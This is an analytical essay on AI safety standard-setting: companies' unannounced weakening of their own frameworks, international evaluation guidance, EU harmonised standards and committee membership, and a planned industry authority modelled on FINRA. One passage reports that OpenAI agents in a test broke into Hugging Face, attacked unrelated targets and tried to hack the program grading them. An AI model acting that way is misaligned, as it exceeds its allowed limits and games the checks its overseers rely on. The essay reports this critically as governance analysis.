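No existing body can enforce a shared minimum across companies. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain, but it does not penalize a company for missing a shared minimum. A company can therefore reduce its exposure to fines by promising less. European rules also draw on these frameworks, so the frameworks' wording has legal consequences there too.

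### Revisions that companies did not announce

If a floor comes from company policies, companies can lower it by editing them. Until September 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example ("e.g. 2x"). In version 3.0 of its policy, the company removed the number and referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Had it kept the number, two of the three companies would have named a doubling, and Anterola and colleagues could hardly have presented five times the trend as common ground.

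Zhu measured how often this happens. The study collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could be retrieved and followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what the company tests, what triggers an action or what the company must then do. Zhu then checked whether the company's own changelog or announcement told readers about it. xAI published no such account for any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes:

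| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only which commitment or type of commitment changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies clearly announced 48 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment but only 30 percent of those that weakened one. They left similar shares of both out of their announcements entirely, so the gap arose mainly because they described the weakening changes more vaguely.

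Anthropic's gap on hacking began with one of these unannounced changes. Version 2.2 promised to maintain a list of capabilities, including hacking, that might need stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the promise, and Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision, which ran to more than 14,000 words. Anthropic was much more open about a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up such commitments.

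These figures depend on many judgments about wording. Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. No second person coded the changes independently. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies did not clearly announce fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the share they did not mention at all fell from 53 to 30 percent, so that second figure is much less certain. No comparable count exists for other industries, so nobody can say whether AI companies are unusually secretive.

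If a common standard adopted wording that a company had weakened in its own policy, the policy's earlier text could serve as the baseline needed to support a claim of capture. Weakening the policy is not itself capture, because the company wrote it and may have good reasons to change it.

The simplest remedy is a redline, a copy of the new policy with every change marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full. Its redline showed all five material changes, but the written summaries published with it did not clearly identify two of them. California's law already requires companies to justify a material change within 30 days, but a company can explain why it changed a policy without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every material change and its direction.

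This would help outsiders notice when a company weakens a promise, but the company could still weaken it. Anterola and colleagues published their comparison on 20 July 2026, twelve days after Anthropic issued version 3.4. Anthropic then changed the automated-research threshold in its compliance document to match the new version. A standards body could avoid having to keep up with such revisions by writing the minimum in its own words and changing it only through its own procedure.

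## Common tests written through public bodies

Public bodies could write the common minimum themselves instead of starting from the companies' policies, and two attempts are under way. Ten governments and public authorities have agreed on guidance for testing AI models, and the European Union has ordered standards that give legal protection to companies that follow them. Developers have less control over these texts than over their own frameworks, but they still decide who may test their unreleased models. In Europe, many of the people writing the standards also work for technology companies.

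### From San Diego to Seoul

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has since changed its name and now concentrates on how to measure what AI can do.

In December 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, hosted the Network's members and company representatives in San Diego. The Network published the results in February 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight points of agreement and five open questions. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide beforehand what a test is for, describe their methods so others can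 repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not settled how much evaluators should publish, or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it.

The Network completed its first guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul that company leaders and civil society groups also attended. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the members did not jointly answer several of the open questions. Instead, the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a post on one of them. In February the members had agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in them, but the July guidance has no recommendation on this.

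AISI says the open questions came out of discussions with the AI industry. The published accounts of the two meetings do not name the companies or report what they asked for, so it is hard to tell what the companies contributed. The American government's influence is easier to see. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft standard for automated benchmarks. The July guidance repeatedly refers readers to that draft for details. CAISI describes its work as "in close concert with industry" and promises to keep advocating for American interests in the Network. A developer could therefore influence the Network through CAISI, though there is no evidence that any has.

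A small group of governments was likely to work faster than a global one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compared possible groupings before the Network existed. It rated a club of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gave a worldwide committee the opposite ratings. Its example of a standard suited to the small club was safety thresholds for frontier models, which the Network's guidance does not contain.

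### What the guidance settles

*Best Practice*, the July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It leaves out red-teaming, most questions about agents, uplift studies, assessments that need specialist knowledge, and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). The Network plans to cover agents next.

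Its most exact recommendation concerns how to divide up the tasks. Evaluators often have to adjust their instructions and settings before a model shows what it can do. If they make these adjustments on the same tasks that they later report, the score comes out too high. They should therefore split the tasks into three separate sets. For a benchmark of 200 tasks, the suggested proportions would give roughly this:

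| Set | Tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 5 | Trying things out by hand |
| Tuning | 145 | Adjusting instructions and settings |
| Evaluation | 50 | The reported score |

Using fewer tasks makes the result less precise. A score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on 50 tasks, compared with 7 points on all 200. The guidance calls the proportions a rule of thumb and recommends calculating how many tasks a test needs.

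Evaluators should also keep complete logs, run each task several times, check automatic graders against human judgments, and record which settings they tried and discarded. An evaluator who recorded the discarded settings could not quietly present the best of many runs as the only one.

### Three scores for one model

The evaluator still chooses the purpose of the test, the benchmark, the settings and the way of adding up the results. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts at every task in a benchmark, and the evaluator gives it nine attempts at each. The guidance allows all of these scores:

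| What counts as the score | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 20% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once | 87% |
| Share of tasks solved in most attempts | 2% |

Each measure can be right for some purpose. A customer who wants a reliable assistant cares about the last figure, while a thief who can try nine times cares about the second. The Network advises evaluators to pick the measure that fits the purpose and document the choice. It suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk but does not require them. A reader of the full report could then see why two evaluators got such different scores, but if a law referred only to "the score", a developer could still favour the convenient one.

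*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so a company gains little by influencing it and has more reason to lobby whoever later sets one.

### What only the developer can provide

The guidance is addressed to evaluators and sets no duties for developers, but evaluators need developers' help to follow several of its recommendations. Although evaluators can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, only the developer of a closed model can switch off its safeguards, confirm which version is answering, or reveal its reasoning for evaluators to log. Evaluators also need the developer's permission to test a model before release. Neither the February consensus nor the July guidance specifies what access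 developers should give, so the institutes still depend on agreements like the American ones, which developers can end.

Access also affects whether test tasks stay secret. ISED's post recommends withholding a large part of each test set and suggests that bodies like the Network's members hold it. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the tasks must pass through them, much as users' questions on Chatbot Arena did. The tasks then stay secret from the developer only if it agrees not to store or read them.

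The guidance recommends that evaluators check whether their first results are broadly in line with the developer's own reported scores and investigate large differences, because software faults or a company's cost-cutting can make a model perform worse than it should. This is sensible, but the suggested check uses the exploratory set of two to five tasks, so it can miss a real decline. A faulty copy whose success rate had fallen from 80 to 60 percent would still solve at least four tasks out of five about a third of the time.

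If an honest evaluator testing for dangerous abilities finds a higher score than the developer reported, comparing the two may lead the evaluator to spend time looking for a mistake that does not exist. The Canadian post recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which would at least show readers where pressure to match the developer's score might come from.

### How a European standard gets legal effect

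The European Union goes further than the Network because its official standards, known as harmonised standards, can change a company's legal position under the AI Act. The European Commission described the process in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. With the voting procedure of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which they described in an annex, it runs as follows:

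1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request.
2. Their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, drafts the text in working groups.
3. Anyone with an interest can comment on the finished draft through a national standards body.
4. The national standards bodies vote.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and the request.
6. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
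7. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

After the sixth step, authorities treat a company that follows the standard as complying with the duties the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". For example, the Act requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system, such as software that helps choose employees, be "acceptable", and a standard can turn this requirement into a list of steps. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a company may itself judge whether it has followed those steps.

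Deciding what is acceptable is partly a question of values. *Standardised bias?* describes the dilemma this creates for CEN and CENELEC. They can answer such questions themselves, though critics think they lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek a consensus among groups with different interests, which may be impossible.

JTC 21's current work covers high-risk systems, not frontier models as such, and the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The committee's work therefore tells us more about how companies behave in a publicly supervised process than about how they would shape a test for biological weapons risk.

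### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one for *Bias baked in* (2025). The group searched mainly on LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whom others clearly described as members, and found 143.

| Background | People | Share |
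|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Experts from companies and consultancies made up 55 percent of the sample. The sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If the total were exactly 200, their real share could be from 39 to 68 percent, depending on who was missing. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants may well advertise committee work on LinkedIn more often than civil servants do.

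Frontier developers made up a small part of the total. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, in fields such as telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, came from American corporations. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees from Microsoft, four from IBM, two from Amazon, and at least one from Google.

In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry still had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in its 2026 reply it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a closed platform, and the Commission did not explain in its reply whether independent consultants would count as "independents". Its count is fairly close to Corporate Europe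 Observatory's, in which people who worked for neither companies nor consultancies made up 45 percent of the sample.

The number of seats companies hold probably matters less than how they use them. A company with offices in several countries can join each country's standards body and appear in several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. Delegation heads must present the position their national committee has agreed on, but they can influence that position beforehand. Because votes belong to countries rather than interest groups, there is no equivalent of the American one-third limit.

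The committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, did not dispute the imbalance of resources, saying that large corporations usually have an advantage over nonprofit groups "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". He also said that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones.

### An international standard the Commission rejected

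The clearest case of a safeguard affecting a standard's text began with an effort to have Europe adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. American technology companies pushed hard for this, according to an expert active in both the international committee and its European counterpart, JTC 21. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard also became JTC 21's editor for the matching European item.

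The international standard dealt with risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition of risk, a company selling recruitment software could have weighed its own opportunities and profit against discrimination towards applicants.

JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and replace the rest. The Commission separately examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. Industry had supplied both the draft and the editor but still did not get the text adopted. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the Act provided the baseline that private standards usually lack, and officials and committee members could cite it.

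The companies' push is known only from an anonymous source, but the Commission confirmed the conflict over risk. No published drafts show how much of the change came from officials and how much from other experts. The dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, where they can advise but not vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked every draft and found more problems, including faults in the level of technical detail. The Commission had relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, but it decided to use its own staff for AI. This avoided a conflict of interest, since Ernst & Young had people on the committee.

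### Funded seats without votes

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standard-setting, gives small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups a right to be represented. The EU pays one organisation for each. The European Commission reported these average yearly grants, which cover all their work on standards and not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
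| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

These seats carry no vote, but they still give their holders influence, because the people who lead a working group help decide when it has reached consensus. Small Business Standards leads the group that handled the quality management standard. It also represents businesses, so its influence is a check on large companies more than on industry as a whole.

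Several participants from civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, said the effect would be visible only after the votes. In its reply, the Commission described grants, meetings and posts but gave no example of a passage that a funded group had changed. Civil society groups have a real part in the work, but their effect on the text is unproven.

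Funding does not remove every obstacle. One nonprofit expert needed nine months to get access to documents. The four organisations also have no automatic right to attend the international committees, and companies can settle a draft there before it reaches Europe. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones.

### Late standards postponed the law

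JTC 21's delays have had larger consequences than any single clause. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the timeline. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025. In May 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Rules for uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI built into other regulated products apply from August 2028. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

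A company that preferred no rules could therefore gain 16 months from a slow committee without weakening any requirement. Some interviewees in *Bias baked in* suspected that large technology companies were delaying on purpose, to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no document proving this. The work may also have been slow because nobody had used harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights before. The delay also hurt companies that wanted legal certainty.

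The Commission could have written common specifications itself, but in February 2026 it was not planning to and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that JTC 21 had set strict time limits for dealing with comments to speed up its work. These limits make stalling harder, but a trade union with one specialist will find them harder to meet than Microsoft will.

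In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the rules for setting standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, clarify when it may use common specifications, and make it easier for smaller firms to take part. The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system, under certain conditions. That could help good outside tests become official sooner, but also tests written by developers.

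### What outsiders may see

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission had earlier defended the committee's openness in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), pointing out that transparency is part of the code of conduct that participants must respect. The same code restricts participants from revealing who the other participants are or whom they work for.

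The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI, along with its technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to ban such companies from the committee, but it doesn't justify withholding a list of who works for them. The Commission also argued that drafts are not yet part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

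In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not yet satisfied. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the EU's highest court had ordered access to finished standards but had never ruled on access to minutes or lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

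The Ombudsman's staff had inspected internal documents, so her assessment is better support for the Commission's review than the Commission's own word. But she was judging whether the Commission did its job properly, not whether a company had steered a particular draft. Her suggestions about openness do not bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies.

### The code for general-purpose models

Frontier developers come under a different text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised on 10 July 2025. The independent chairs who led the drafting included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and several academics. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions.

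Model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops that other participants did not attend. In January 2025, six months before the final version, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the developers would do most of the work there. Its report *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses large technology companies of weakening the rules for advanced AI. Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver presented the first draft as a way to make developers, most of them from outside Europe, mitigate risks that they are uniquely placed to address.

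The separate workshops are evidence of unequal access, which is not the same as control. The chairs may have needed to ask companies what their testing teams could do, and the companies were unlikely to discuss confidential methods in front of competitors and campaigners. Because the chairs published drafts, outsiders can see whether a duty to test became weaker, but it is harder to find out who asked for the change if it was discussed in a closed workshop. A public summary of each company's requests and the chairs' answers would have provided most of this missing information without revealing trade secrets.

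The final code's safety chapter requires that an evaluation's result reflect the model and not a fault in the test, hold under real conditions, and be reproducible by others. A developer can design its own test to meet all three requirements. Evaluators might use the Network's guidance to show that a test meets them, since it covers the same topics and the EU has agreed to it. The guidance would then have some influence in Europe even though it is voluntary.

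The code is also legally weaker than a harmonised standard. The Commission presents it as a comparable way to comply with the Act, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard gives the presumption of conformity. Frontier developers therefore have a reason to want such a standard for their models. If the Commission requests one from CEN and CENELEC under the present rules, developers with offices in several European countries will be able to join several of the national committees that decide national votes on it.

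## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI in the United States. It would write standards for testing models before release and certify the outside auditors who check AI companies. They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. But according to press reports, no federal agency would supervise the AI authority.

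### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). It would follow FINRA's model instead of being a new federal agency. Hassabis wanted it to test the most powerful models before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected industry to provide most of the money because the work needs top technical staff and a great deal of computing power.

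The Trump administration was interested at first. On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with input from industry. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style body.

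Accounts differ on why the draft executive order did not go ahead, though they could both be true. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese journalist 李, puts more weight on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also mentions a report that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

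The pressure grew when, during a test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He called for frontier developers in democratic countries to establish common safety standards. The three companies had already been discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

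OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December, and the plan may have changed since September.

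Few of the details come from the companies. Hassabis's proposal, Amodei's call for common standards and OpenAI's confirmation are on the record. The authority's name, launch date and functions, and the decision to do without government oversight, come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Several other outlets relied on the same report, so their coverage adds little confidence. Stan notes that The Next Web had not verified the story independently.

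### What the authority would do

李 lists the functions that the companies reportedly have in mind:

- supporting third-party tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made voluntarily
- certifying auditing organisations and individual auditors

Three of the four would be new for an industry body in this field. The existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. According to its founding announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the Forum would advance evaluations and benchmarks and build a public library of solutions to support industry standards. It has mostly written guidance, such as the taxonomy of tests, and has asked outsiders to comment on a framework for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting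 around a model's safeguards. It promised to review those comments "in consultation with our members". A developer can ignore such guidance with little consequence, but ignoring the authority would be harder if customers or insurers began to accept only audits by certified auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources, and some wanted to add more tests to CAISI's. Nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. Hassabis's July proposal described an organisation that would test models before release. If the authority only writes standards for other people's tests, its role will be narrower than he proposed. That may be reasonable if CAISI gets the staff and computing power to do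 the testing. If it doesn't, there may be nobody able to apply the standards independently.

Membership and enforcement were also undecided. A private body can expel a member or withdraw a certificate, but these penalties matter only if outsiders care about the membership or the certificate.

### Who would count as a frontier developer

Scope, the first of the six control points, has caused the most dispute. The authority would set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, although 李 adds that their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

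Different definitions of "frontier" can favour different companies. Suppose the authority called a model frontier if it scored within ten points of the best model on a capability index. If the best model scores 90, the cut-off is 80, and a rival's model at 82 needs evaluation. A few months later the best score is 95 and the cut-off is 85, so the same model no longer needs evaluation, although it is no less dangerous. A fixed definition instead covers more developers over time. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and as computing gets cheaper, smaller developers will cross that threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier.

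Leaving Meta out of the first round could help or harm it. Meta would avoid the cost of testing, which is an advantage over the three founders, but it might have no say in the first standards and would have to meet them later. The net effect depends on whether large buyers demand certified models, as Walmart demanded certified food. If they did, Meta would lose sales. Otherwise, exclusion would mostly exempt it from the cost of testing.

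Open-weight developers have the more specific worry that a standard might require a developer to monitor how people use its model, or to withdraw the model after a serious incident. OpenAI can do both with a model on its own servers, but a developer can do neither once thousands of people have downloaded its model, however safe the model is. Such a requirement could have a sound safety reason, because nobody can recall a dangerous open model, but it would also benefit the authority's founders, who sell mainly closed models. Someone without a stake in either kind of model should decide whether the requirement is justified.

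### The other control points in the plan

The authority is meant to turn the companies' existing promises into specific practices, so the threshold would probably start from their own documents. The least demanding promise could then become the standard, as with Anterola and colleagues' common floor, and the founders could edit their policies before the standard is written. Outsiders could compare the finished standard with a saved copy of each company's policy from July 2026, when Hassabis made his proposal.

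Incident reporting rules also need a threshold. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal. He still considered it one of the two main reasons to slow down AI development, because a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. If developers had to report only incidents that caused injury or more than, say, $1 million in losses, this attack would not have qualified. A better threshold would also take into account what the agents attempted and whether their developer had lost control of them.

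The reports do not specify how models would be tested or who would see the test tasks in advance. If engineers on loan from the founding companies wrote the tasks, those companies would have an advantage like OpenAI's with FrontierMath. CAISI or a university could hold the tasks instead.

Recognising testers could give the authority the most power without it having to test anything, because it would decide who is qualified to audit the companies that founded it. Two people are reportedly under discussion as scientific advisers: Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both are well qualified, but METR would be an obvious candidate for certification, so Barnes would have a stake in the criteria, and Christiano's board seat connects him to one of the founders. GFSI keeps the owners of certification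 schemes off its steering committee for a similar reason. Requiring advisers to step aside from decisions about their own organisations would help with individual cases, but not with general criteria that happen to suit METR or OpenAI.

The candidates for chief executive and chair included Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, while 李 wrote that the group had not contacted everyone on the list. A respected chair from outside the industry can resist pressure from the founding companies only if the rules make it difficult for them to remove the chair or cut the budget.

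As for revision, nobody seems to have explained publicly how the authority would change its standards or who could propose a change.

### How FINRA gets its authority

In 1938 Congress passed a law that let American stockbrokers form associations to police their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main such association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokerage firms. It now oversees more than 3,000 firms, and firms that trade securities with the public generally have to belong to it.

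FINRA writes rules of conduct, runs qualifying exams, inspects firms and punishes violations. To change a rule, its board approves a proposal and files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes public comments and then approves or rejects it. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

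By law, the SEC may approve a rule only if it serves purposes such as preventing fraud and protecting investors, and does not burden competition more than those purposes require. The condition on competition would be very useful for AI standards. Suppose the AI authority decided to certify only auditors that had already tested three frontier models. Under FINRA's procedure, a new auditing firm could object in public, and a federal agency would have to decide whether the restriction was necessary. The AI plan, as reported, would let the founders adopt the rule without answering the objection.

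On FINRA's board, members of the public with no significant business ties to the industry must outnumber industry members, and small firms elect some of the industry members. The largest brokers therefore can't control the board by themselves.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned AI authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
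| Approval of rules | By the SEC, usually after public comment | No government oversight |
| Board | More public than industry members | No public share reported |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with appeal to the SEC | Not set out |
| Funding | Mostly fees from member firms | Probably mostly from industry |

The planned authority would therefore be private and funded by industry, like FINRA, but apparently without the public controls that FINRA has. Industry funding is also riskier without compulsory membership. A broker that dislikes a FINRA rule has to keep paying its fees unless it gives up its business with the public. If the three AI companies each paid a third of the authority's budget and were free to leave, any one of them could threaten to withdraw its share over a test it disliked.

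### Where FINRA itself fell short

FINRA's record is a warning against relying too much on its model, even with a law behind it. Bernard Madoff ran a member firm for decades and had served on the governing board of FINRA's predecessor. After his arrest in 2008, FINRA pointed out that he had committed the fraud in his investment advisory business, which was outside its jurisdiction. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that staff had received several warnings about Allen Stanford, who sold worthless certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. Staff were held back partly by doubt about whether the certificates were securities that FINRA could regulate. In both cases, FINRA's narrow scope helped the fraud continue. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated complaints, so public supervision alone did not solve the problem.

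Some brokers complain that FINRA has too much power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped it from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought that letting a private body put a company out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional. If Congress let an AI authority impose real penalties, it would probably have to put a public agency above that authority, to protect the companies being punished as well as the public.

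Steele (2026), in an article for the Roosevelt Institute, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in governing AI but can't replace public oversight. FINRA's history supports both conclusions. Without FINRA, the SEC would have needed far more staff to run exams and routine inspections for thousands of firms. But FINRA's rules have force because a statute requires firms to join, and outsiders have some protection because a federal agency can overrule FINRA.

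### Whether to start without a law

Supporters can argue that a private body would move faster. The European committee on AI standards needed nearly three and a half years to produce its first standard. The companies hoped to go from Hassabis's proposal to a working authority in well under a year. Congress was also moving slowly before the midterm elections in November, and the White House wanted the companies to go first. Without a common standard, each company would keep following its own policy and could weaken it at any time.

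The companies also have information about incidents that outsiders lack. OpenAI has detailed logs of what its agents did in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has investigated similar but less severe incidents of its own. A shared reporting rule could spread this knowledge to other developers within weeks. Incident reporting depends less on an independent body than any other planned function, because even a modest report would give outsiders more information than they would otherwise get.

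The reported history also weakens the charge that the founders wanted to avoid government control. They first wanted a body with federal oversight, and Meta and Nvidia, two companies outside the plan, reportedly helped to stop it. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this makes it harder to show that the founders intended capture. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying in June that safety frameworks should come "through democratic institutions". Critics can still hold OpenAI to that statement, since three months later the company was planning a body without government oversight.

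The sharpest criticism came from Cohere, a Canadian developer. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was about who drafts the rules, who may take part and whose interests the rules serve. Cohere competes with the three founders, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so it would have a lot to do to meet a demanding standard. These are reasons to discount its complaint somewhat, but they would also make Cohere one of the first to notice if the authority raised rivals' costs without making models safer.

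Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei, its CEO, wants to slow down. An agreed limit on progress could help the leader keep its position. A test standard carries less of this risk because rivals that pass the test can still catch up. Antitrust law usually allows competitors to write safety standards together, but an agreement to limit how fast they improve their products is much harder to defend. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

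Other critics doubt that the authority would do much. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. A participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations without solving the underlying problem. If this is right, the more likely danger is that the authority will be too weak to control what is tested but will still give Congress a reason to delay acting.

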